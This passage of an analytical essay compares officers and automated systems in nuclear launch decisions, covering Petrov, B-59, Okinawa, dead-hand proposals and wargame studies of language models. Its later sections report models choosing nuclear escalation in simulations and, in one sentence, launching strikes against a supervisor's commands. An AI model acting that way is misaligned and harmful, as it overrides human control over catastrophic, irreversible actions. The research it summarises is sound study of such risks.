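Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The computers reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more.

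Petrov expected any American first strike to be massive. An account published by the National Security Archive quotes him as later explaining that people don't start a war "with only five missiles". He also spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. He knew that the satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could not see over the horizon, so this was weak evidence in the first few minutes.

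Accounts differ on what Petrov reported. In the one just quoted, he decided not to notify his superiors. In others he told them it was a false alarm, and the general in charge of Soviet missile defence units later said that he himself had been the first to hear Petrov's report. Either way, Petrov did not pass the warning on as a real attack. He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and had not. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on a rare alignment between sunlight on high clouds and the satellites' orbits.

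Calling Petrov the man who saved the world probably overstates his role. He had no missiles, no launch keys and no authority to order a launch. According to Podvig's reconstruction, the leaders would have waited for explosions before ordering a launch, even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. They might have departed from that procedure out of fear, but several more people would first have had to believe the satellite warning.

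Petrov's case shows that an officer can weigh an alarm against something the computer left out, here how a sane enemy would begin a war. This argument is much weaker in a bunker that has lost contact with the capital. A decapitation attack might well use only a few, so an officer cut off from Moscow would have little reason to be reassured by a count of five missiles. Petrov also had working telephones, and he lost nothing by waiting because the predicted impact would show whether the alarm was real. Perimeter's crew, by contrast, would take over after its instruments had already registered explosions.

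Another officer might have reached the opposite conclusion that night. Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that expert judgement is "noisy", meaning that similar experts with the same information often disagree. An awkward consequence of giving officers real discretion is that the outcome depends partly on who is on duty.

### The submarine B-59

Petrov judged a warning without controlling a weapon. The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had a weapon and very little information.

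On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The US Navy had told Moscow it would use this signal, but the crew apparently never got the message. The submarine had been under water too long to hear from Moscow, its batteries were low, and the air inside was hot and foul. It carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

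Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on the submarine B-59, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, the boat's political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. In 1997, Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when an American aircraft dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them. He said the captain could have dived on instinct, and then nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at them or around them. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov cast the only vote against. Orlov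 recalled that the captain's colleagues talked him out of firing, but this does not establish that there was a formal vote.

It is also unclear whether the officers had permission to fire. Standing orders allowed them to use the torpedo only on a command from Moscow, but some submariners remembered an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if an attack holed the hull. They seem to have been able to fire it, since it did not need an unlock code from shore.

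The B-59 incident is the closest known case to that of the officers in the bunker, because the submarine's crew had lost contact, heard explosions and had a nuclear weapon they could probably fire. But the torpedo would have hit warships rather than cities, and the crew could surface to find out whether there was a war. An officer at a missile site may have no similar way to check.

If Orlov is right, the case is evidence against relying on officers' judgement as much as for it. One experienced officer drew the wrong conclusion, and there was no launch because another officer with enough standing to argue happened to be present. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, describes decisions in the crisis as spread across many layers of both militaries, which means that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could be sure of preventing such a mistake.

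### The launch order on Okinawa

The only such story from a missile site is also the most doubtful. John Bordne, then an airman, was on shift in the early hours of 28 October 1962 on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule. His unit operated Mace missiles, which were nuclear cruise missiles with targets in Asia. According to *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, Bordne said the missile operations centre at Kadena Air Base radioed a coded order to launch.

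*The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) made his account widely known. In that account, the order covered 32 missiles and the codes matched. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer in the field, was still suspicious because the alert level was one step below the level at which he expected a launch order, and some targets were outside the Soviet Union. He telephoned the operations centre to check the order, and the major there repeated it. Bassett then insisted that the major either raise the alert level or cancel the launch, and the major cancelled it.

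A lieutenant at another site, whose targets were all in the Soviet Union, refused to accept that Bassett could overrule the major and told his crew to proceed. Bordne said Bassett ordered armed men sent to stop the lieutenant. Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October* points out that Bordne knew of this confrontation only from hearing one side of a telephone call.

Tovish researched the story through a three-hour interview, a chapter of Bordne's unpublished memoir and more than 50 emails, according to an extract on the History News Network site. A second veteran supported Bordne, but anonymously. But Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* reports that other veterans of the missile force reject the account. A historian of the Mace units, who had heard the story from Bordne and disagreed with him about the alert level, left it out of his book.

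The number of possible witnesses also makes Bordne's account hard to believe. If the order went to all eight crews, and each had eight men like his, more than 60 people were on duty when it arrived. Military secrecy could explain decades of silence, but once the Air Force had let Bordne speak, one would expect more than one anonymous witness. The account is probably wrong in at least some important respects, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

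Even if every detail is true, the crews had not lost contact with their commanders. They had received a mistaken order with valid codes, and Bassett exposed the mistake by telephone. The story would therefore show an officer refusing to treat matching codes as sufficient, an issue Harold Hering later raised. It would also show how much depended on the individual, because the lieutenant was ready to obey the same order.

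### The briefcase in August 1991

When hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, Soviet officers had to decide who their commander was.

Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea with the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal through which he could authorise nuclear use. At 4.32 pm on 18 August, nearly all their lines went dead. On the last working radio telephone, they reached a local exchange, where the operator told them only that there was "a breakdown". Soon the exchange stopped answering too. Duty officers in Moscow heard that a rock slide had cut a cable. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the officers' testimony from a book by the prosecutors who investigated the coup.

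The plotters had cut Gorbachev's communication lines at Foros. The officers on duty in Omaha in 1961 had considered an attack and an equipment failure, but the cause at Foros was a struggle inside the government. A program or an officer that treated the loss of the president's link as a sign of attack would have been wrong. The leader of the briefcase team was off duty in a nearby town and learned what was happening when a border guard colonel gave him a transistor radio. He heard that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, but he had reason to doubt this because the president was due to fly home that day.

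The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who both supported the coup, had briefcases of their own. Tsypkin writes that well-informed sources suggest the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters from issuing commands to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also deactivated the two remaining briefcases. The three commanders' agreement is plausible but rests on second-hand reports. They may have acted out of self-interest, since they doubted that the coup would succeed and openly siding with it would have exposed them to revenge if it failed.

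The plotters never ordered a launch, so the officers did not refuse one. The episode is instead relevant to the risk of a launch without cause. It suggests that senior officers may keep nuclear weapons away from people whose authority they doubt, at least when the outcome is uncertain and they have a few days to watch events. But Tsypkin also describes the briefcase officers and their superiors in Moscow meekly accepting the KGB's interference, so although they launched nothing, they did not defend the legal chain of command.

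### Choosing and training the crews

The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which checks their health, service record and conduct, and requires supervisors and colleagues to report worrying changes. The programme mainly guards against launching without cause. Screening for drink, drugs or mental illness does little to predict whether a healthy officer would recognise a false alarm.

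Training is meant to make officers willing to launch. Blair writes in *Loose cannons* (2020) that a typical crew member carried out hundreds of mock launches over several years. Instructors told trainees that their readiness to turn the keys was crucial to deterrence and had them sign documents professing "unreserved willingness" to do so. In every exercise the war escalated and the launch order came, and nobody practised deciding that an attack had not happened.

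Hering's case fits this pattern. He was removed from training after he asked how to know that an order came from a sane president. His question was a good one, because the alert order that Blair's crew found valid in October 1973 had not come from President Nixon. Blair later learned that officials led by Henry Kissinger had issued it while Nixon, who had been drinking, was asleep. The crew did not know this, and they would have checked a launch order in much the same way.

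This training makes sense for a crew that only carries out orders, because someone else makes the decision and hesitation weakens retaliation. It would poorly prepare an officer to decide whether there has been an attack. A state that wanted missile crews to use discretion would have to recruit people like Hering instead of dismissing them, and it would then be less sure that they would launch.

Screening also has limits, as a scandal in 2013 and 2014 showed. In the spring of 2013 the Air Force took 17 launch officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota off duty after a poor inspection. In January 2014 it announced that officers at Malmstrom in Montana, Blair's old base, had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, some by text message. Investigators had found the cheating by chance during a drug inquiry. They eventually implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the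 base's launch crews, and nine commanders lost their posts.

The officers generally did not need to cheat to pass. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary at the time, blamed a culture in which commanders treated anything short of a perfect score as a failure and used the scores to decide promotions. There is no sign that any of the officers would have launched without cause, and cheating on a test is weak evidence that they would have.

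It is more troubling that so many officers behaved in the same way and so few reported it, because a reliability programme depends on colleagues speaking up. The second launch vote may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because crews who share a base, a boss and a set of illicit answers may make the same errors. Bad management can cause such errors in several crews at once.

### Would people retaliate?

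Several experiments have asked people to make a nuclear decision, though none can reproduce the destruction of one's country. The most realistic is The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. (The "biscuit" is the card with the president's codes.) The participant plays the president, learns of an incoming nuclear strike and has minutes to respond before it destroys the American land-based missiles. Advisers offer three options for retaliation.

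Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, and often escalated the conflict, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt had earlier described an even stronger tendency, saying of the participants up to that point that "only very few decided not to respond", according to a Guardian article reproduced in the International Society for Presence Research's *'15 minutes to save the world'*.

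These results are some evidence that people will retaliate when they believe they are under attack, but also that they will launch on a mistaken belief, since participants chose to launch before anything had landed. This is a mixed result for a government that worries about both failing to retaliate and launching by mistake. The setting also differs from a bunker cut off from command in ways that probably matter. Participants had advisers, working communications and a deadline that pressed them to use the missiles or lose them, and pressing a button in a headset had no real consequences.

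The choice also depends on how the options are presented. Weiner ran a separate survey experiment in which some people saw an explicit option not to launch and others saw only different strikes. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that without it, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy. If this carries over to officers, whoever writes the bunker's checklist has a large influence on the decision. An officer who is legally free to hold fire may be less likely to do so if the checklist gives only the steps for launching.

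A much larger survey points the same way, though it concerns first use rather than retaliation. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was certain to win. Respondents chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city.

When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, support was 13.8 percent if the scenario gave no figure for American deaths and 50 percent if the strike would save 40,000 American soldiers. People who favoured harsh punishment in domestic politics were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who favoured it least. In the groups whose only nuclear option would kill two million people, 27.6 percent chose to strike. When the smaller strike was also an option, 40 percent chose one of the two strikes.

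So ordinary people are more willing to use nuclear weapons than the idea of a nuclear taboo implies, and the losses in this scenario were far smaller than those a nuclear attack would cause. Support for retaliation would probably be higher after millions of deaths at home. But roughly 70 percent of preferences in the survey were for continuing the ground war, many of them on moral grounds, and presumably not all of these people would change their minds if they were missile officers. Saying what one's country should do is also easier than turning a launch key oneself.

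McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, ask why a second strike seems so certain when it may gain nothing of social or material value. They argue that humans share a thirst for revenge, which evolved because it discouraged attackers. If they are right, an officer whose country has been destroyed might launch even though launching could no longer save anyone. The paper does not measure how many officers would do so.

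Post, Slovic and McDermott, in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, report that 89 percent of a surveyed military sample expected to feel high levels of anger after a significant military escalation against them, while 29 percent expected high levels of fear. Angry people tend to underestimate risks and take more of them, while fearful people tend to become more cautious.

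An officer who believes the alarm will feel the same rage whether the attack is real or not, and that rage may make the officer less willing to spend another hour checking the lines.

It seems likely that most trained officers with clear evidence of a nuclear attack would launch and that some would not, though nobody can responsibly estimate the proportion. The people in these studies were not missile crews, whose selection and training should make them more willing to launch. But crews train to obey an order, and an officer acting alone would not have one. Yarynich was unsure what he himself would do, which suggests that even insiders may not know.

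### What a record without launches can prove

Nobody launched in any of the famous cases, but there are too few of them to show that officers can be trusted to hold fire. Even if the Petrov, B-59 and Okinawa incidents all happened as usually told, and each really put a launch in an officer's hands, three cases without a launch can rule out only very high launch rates. If officers in such situations launched 63 percent of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no launch in all three cases (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05).

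The record also suffers from survivorship bias. If a mistaken launch would have led to a war that left no historians, any surviving historian would find a record without mistaken launches, however careless the officers had been. This argument is too strong for some of the cases, because a nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer might not have led to all-out war, and the survivors would certainly have written about it. The absence of any known mistaken launch in decades of alerts is therefore some evidence that officers were reliable, but its strength depends on how often they came close to launching, which nobody knows.

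The known cases are also biased in the other direction, though this gets less attention, because an officer who correctly dismisses a false alarm in two minutes does not become famous. Hardly anyone has heard, for example, of the several Soviet missile divisions that recognised a mistaken preliminary command in the 1970s. There may be many more such cases, and if so, officers have a better record than the dramatic stories suggest. Russia Matters quotes General Butler, the former head of US strategic forces, crediting the world's escape from nuclear war to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention". He suspected that divine intervention had contributed more than skill and luck.

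Every alarm so far has been false, so even a complete record could not show whether an officer was excellent at telling false alarms from real attacks or would simply never launch. Both kinds of officer would have made the right decision each time, but the second would be useless for a second strike.

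## How automated launch rules can fail

A simple launch program is easier to check than an officer's judgement, because engineers can feed it test signals and see whether it sends the launch order. But it is much harder to check whether the program's conditions would be met in a real attack and in no other situation.

### Three kinds of program

"Automated launch" covers programs that work in very different ways. The oldest kind follows fixed if-then rules that its designers wrote out in full. According to Yarynich, Perimeter used rules of this kind to check for explosions and a dead link to the General Staff. The same inputs always produce the same result, and an engineer can read the rules and object to them.

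Nuclear forces have used fixed rules for decades, usually with a person making the final decision. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes an exception, a system on early B-52 bombers that would detonate the nuclear bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. But that system would have completed an attack already under way, whereas in an automated second strike the program would start the attack.

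The second kind is a learned classifier, a program trained to sort data into categories. Engineers show it many sensor recordings, each labelled as a missile launch or not, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes out its rule. It then gives each new recording a score, and the designers choose how high a score counts as an attack. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, note that the US military already uses AI to process satellite images and drone video. Nuclear launch based on a classifier's output is still hypothetical.

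The third kind is a language model, such as GPT or Claude, which learns from a huge amount of text and answers prompts with text. It could receive a written description of a crisis and reply with an action and reasons for it. Putting one in charge of a launch is also hypothetical. Researchers test language models on nuclear crises partly because leaders may one day get advice that these programs helped to write.

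### The American dead-hand proposal

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin first made their case for automation. Their main concern was that warning times had shrunk from hours to minutes when missiles replaced bombers, and newer weapons were shrinking them again. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles can fly low, indirect routes that radar has trouble following. The president might be unable to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order in time, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike.

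The 2024 article describes a system in which, after an election and in peacetime, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would store these choices and could run in two modes.

In manual mode, the proposed system would process warning data faster than today's system and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest stored response and authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

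This combines the first two kinds of program. Algorithms would interpret the sensor data, and the response would come from a fixed list of the president's choices. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general artificial intelligence. They also want each task done by several algorithms of different design, whose results must match before the data move forward. If the results differ, a person has to step in.

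Despite its nickname, the proposal differs from Perimeter. As Yarynich described it, Perimeter waited for explosions and a loss of communications, then left the decision to a crew. The American system in automatic mode would launch once it detected incoming weapons, perhaps while the president was still alive and in contact. It would therefore be an automated form of launch on warning, without the much better evidence available after impact.

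### Would automation solve the problem?

The worry about time is real but not new, since missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could already reach Washington in about six minutes. An automated system that relies on the same sensors as human operators would also miss any missile those sensors fail to detect. Even the 2019 article says that AI may ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree".

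The time argument is weaker still if the United States can wait. Depp and Scharre would answer new threats by strengthening the second strike, and missile submarines already provide most of what this requires. An enemy cannot reliably find them at sea, and a faster missile does not make them easier to find. The 2019 article considers a stronger second strike as an alternative, with missiles on roads and railways as its main example, but does not assess what the existing American submarines provide.

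Submarines do not fully secure retaliation, however, because they protect the weapons but not the people who can order their use. According to Blair, American submarine crews have needed an unlock code from outside since 1997. If an attack killed everyone who could send that code, the missiles might survive but be unusable. A program could fill this gap, but so could surviving commanders or sealed letters like Britain's. Because the submarines can wait for days, none of these methods would have to produce a decision in six minutes.

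The proposed system could also fail to retaliate after a real attack, because it would need working sensors, computers and transmitters after an attack aimed at them. Requiring all the algorithms to agree makes automatic retaliation less likely. If three algorithms each recognised 95 percent of real attacks and their errors were independent, all three would recognise only about 86 percent. In the other 14 percent, the system would refer the decision to people who might already be dead.

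Lowther and McGiffin are more persuasive about panic. A president who has never practised for a nuclear attack would have to choose a response within minutes, while on the way to a bunker. A choice made calmly in advance might well be better, and they add in the 2019 article that AI can compare options "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". But manual mode would provide most of this benefit, since the president would see the earlier choice and could still reject it. With automatic mode, a president in a crisis would still face a frightening decision, but earlier, when deciding whether to switch it on. The stored choices would also have the same weakness as Eisenhower's instructions, because someone would have written them for hypothetical attacks.

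Supporters of automation could also argue that a machine cannot mutiny, although neither article makes this argument. Mutiny matters little for American land-based missiles, which can launch even if a crew refuses. It matters more in a bunker like Perimeter's, where a refusal might stop retaliation altogether. A program would remove that risk, but it would also remove the chance that an officer refuses because the alarm is false.

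The argument also depends on the program doing what its designers specified. That assumption is reasonable for fixed rules but less so for language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

### Unforeseen cases

A fixed rule covers only the cases its designers thought of. In 1960, the radar at Thule produced a false alarm because nobody had considered that it would detect the moon. Lowther and McGiffin's design would make this problem worse in one respect, because it selects the closest stored scenario even when none fits well. Suppose a president has chosen responses only to large Russian and Chinese attacks, and an unidentified submarine then launches a single missile. Unless the designers had added a way to report that no scenario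 fit, the program would respond with a plan meant for one of those large attacks.

A learned classifier can also fail in a case nobody anticipated, since it can give a high score to something quite unlike its training examples. Language models can take in such a case, but they may fall back on familiar stories. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes Napoleonic wargames run with AI players at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever had happened earlier.

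A local officer is less exposed to this failure if the orders allow the officer to act on doubts. Petrov relied on knowledge about how wars start that his computer lacked, and Depp and Scharre cite his case for this reason. An officer who is only allowed to follow a checklist has the same weakness as the program.

### False and deceived sensors

Faulty sensors and circuits have caused most of the known false alarms, and a single fault can produce several false signs of attack. Lowther and McGiffin compare their algorithms, which must agree with each other, to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They point out that none of the roughly three dozen American nuclear weapons accidents since 1950 caused a nuclear explosion, because the weapons had several safety features.

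The comparison with weapon safety features is weak because those features are fail-safe, so a broken part should normally leave a bomb harmless. But in automatic mode, a false reading that passed the checks would lead to a launch. Different algorithms also add little protection if they all read data from one faulty satellite or learned from the same recordings. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of a stricter version that uses two AI systems with different training data as well as different algorithms.

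An enemy might also deceive the sensors. A country planning a first strike would probably try to make its attack look harmless to avoid triggering an automatic response. With a system like Perimeter, it might imitate a signal from the General Staff so that the equipment registered the leaders as alive. Faking an attack makes more sense for a third party that wants two other countries to destroy each other.

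Officers share much of this weakness because they look at the same displays. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, American Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, with crews involved in both decisions. Depp and Scharre attribute the shootdowns to a mix of human and technical failures that left the crews without effective control of a system they did not fully understand.

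The wording of a display can also affect an analyst's judgment. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that has learned to recognise a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already includes the algorithm's conclusion about why the missile is being fuelled. An officer's main advantage over automated launch is being able to consult a source outside the system, but a crew that has lost contact may not have one.

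### Intrusion

An intruder who broke into a launch program could try to trigger it, disable it or change the stored responses. An attacker might most want to disable it, because the sabotage may go unnoticed until the program fails to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin treat cyberattack as a threat to the current command system, but they do not explain what would protect a system that could authorise a launch by itself.

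There is little public evidence on how likely such an intrusion would be. A launch program cut off from outside networks would be much harder to reach, but it could not be completely isolated because it would still need data from sensors and a path to the missiles. Officers also depend on computers and communication lines, and an intruder could feed them false information or block their codes. But because no software flaw gives direct control of people, an intruder trying to cause a launch through officers would also have to fool or recruit people, possibly at several sites.

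### No nuclear war to learn from

A learned classifier needs examples, and nobody has recordings of one nuclear-armed state attacking another with nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin recognised this in 2019, when they contrasted nuclear war with the game Go, which a program can master by playing repeatedly. In 2024 they noted that existing warning systems collect plenty of data for narrower tasks, such as deciding whether an infrared signal comes from a missile.

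Engineers can train a program to recognise a rocket launch using real data, because countries test missiles and launch space rockets regularly. But to train it to recognise a war, they would have to simulate attacks, and the program would learn the engineers' assumptions about how an enemy would strike.

Peacetime testing can reveal how often an automated launch program raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a real attack. Suppose the program's classifier makes one judgement a minute, or 525,600 a year. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would then produce a false alarm about every two years. If each minute counts as a separate test, engineers would need almost six years without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million. They would still have learned little about how the classifier performs in a crisis, when exercises, jamming and alerts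 change what the sensors pick up.

Officers have never seen a nuclear war either, and the American crews Blair described trained on exercises that always ended in a launch order. But officers also know things from outside those exercises, such as what a storm does to a radio or how governments behave when they want to avoid a war. This makes the lack of data less serious for an officer than for a classifier, though nobody can measure by how much.

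### Speed and recall

People usually caught past false alarms within minutes, but a program fast enough to launch before a missile arrives in six minutes might have fired before anyone found the mistake. Designers could add a delay. Depp and Scharre report that Perimeter waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders before it passes on authority. But each minute of delay reduces the speed that was the reason for automating.

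Letting a human supervisor cancel an automated launch is a poor remedy. Depp and Scharre think it is unrealistic to expect a person to watch a machine passively for hours, then spot its error and take over. They cite the Air France crash of 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as warnings about how people and automated systems interact. AI could also rush leaders who make the launch decision themselves. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that it could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

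Reading a display, talking to a crewmate and opening a safe all take an officer time, and that delay has some value when the alarm is false. Like an automated system, an officer can still make a mistake quickly, especially with a checklist and a deadline.

Neither an officer nor an automated system can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A mistaken launch by officers may involve fewer missiles, however, because officers at other sites who learned of one crew's mistake could still hold fire.

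### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study, reported that all five models tested showed some escalation and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and the studies from 2026 are more informative.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

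Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels.

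| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a lesser choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

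GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a machine would stay level-headed because it has no emotions, since a program with no fear of death can still behave very differently when its prompt includes a deadline.

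Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reported much lower figures in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They then varied the country making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

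The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. The country a model advised affected this share more than the added pressure did. The average was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such a gap is not necessarily bias, since real nuclear doctrines also differ.

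The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone thinking of automating a launch. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent. Designers could make the answers repeatable by changing a setting that causes part of this variation, but that would not make the answers right.

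Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games but in less than 2 percent of answers, partly because each game includes many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made roughly 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, it would occur at least once in 47 percent of games. The rest of the difference must come from the models, which were mostly different versions, and from the design of the tests.

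Whether a model launches probably depends a lot on how the test is designed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a game in which launching guaranteed victory and the other side had no nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version, including those in which it was already winning comfortably. But it rarely used nuclear weapons in Payne's games without a deadline, and almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark.

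The language of the prompt also affected whether the model launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then tried an English prompt that told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes largely from the goals players are given. In their wargame between two nuclear-armed states, the AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the players write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

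Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead point to the training text as a cause. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, so a model has more examples of escalation to imitate. Both explanations could be partly right.

### What the simulations leave unmeasured

The models tested in Payne's study and the benchmark are no longer the newest, although the benchmark is recent. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a post by Scale AI, which helped build it, announced its release on 3 December. Newer models have had at least some informal testing. In a November blog post, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none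 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5, which is another sign that results for one model may not hold for other models from the same company.

None of this measures how often a program would make a mistake in a cut-off silo. A player in these games generally knows who the enemy is and what has happened, and has to decide how far to go. The officers in the bunker must first work out whether anything has happened at all. The games also mostly concern starting or widening a nuclear war while governments still function. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is wrong.

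A more relevant test would give a program a dead communications line, a few sensor readings and a clock. Some cases would be real attacks and many more would be faults with no attack behind them, and researchers would count both the false launches and the failures to retaliate. They could run the same cases with missile officers for comparison. But the test would include only the faults that researchers thought of, and one written in 1960 would probably have left out the rising moon, which US early-warning radar mistook for a missile attack that year.

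## Whether the threat is believed, and whether it should be carried out

Automation might also help before any war began, by making an enemy more certain that retaliation would follow an attack. The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker who does not expect retaliation has no reason to fear it.
2. After a devastating attack, retaliation may no longer protect anyone in the country that suffered it.
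3. An officer who realises this may decline to launch, and the attacker may be counting on that.
4. A program that only checks its conditions will launch anyway, so an attacker who knows about the program should expect retaliation.

The first step is sound, but an attacker does not have to be certain of retaliation to fear it. In an invented example, an attacker gains 10 by destroying a rival's government and loses 1,000 if the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons. The attacker should then expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 percent. If officers would retaliate 70 percent of the time, the expected loss from retaliation is 700. A program that always retaliated would raise this to 1,000, but 700 is already far more than the gain of 10.

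The difference matters more in a crisis, when the attacker's leaders may think war is coming anyway. Suppose they see an 80 percent chance that the other side is about to strike, which would also mean a loss of 1,000. Waiting then has an expected loss of 800. If a first strike leaves a 70 percent chance of retaliation, its expected loss is about 700, so they might attack. If retaliation is certain, they do better to wait. The credibility argument for automation is therefore strongest in this kind of crisis, when people are also most likely to believe a false alarm.

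The third step is weaker than it looks because most people in the simulations and surveys chose to retaliate, and an attacker would usually have to bet on several officers declining, not just one. The fourth step holds only if the program survives the attack and the enemy believes it exists and is switched on.

### Tied hands

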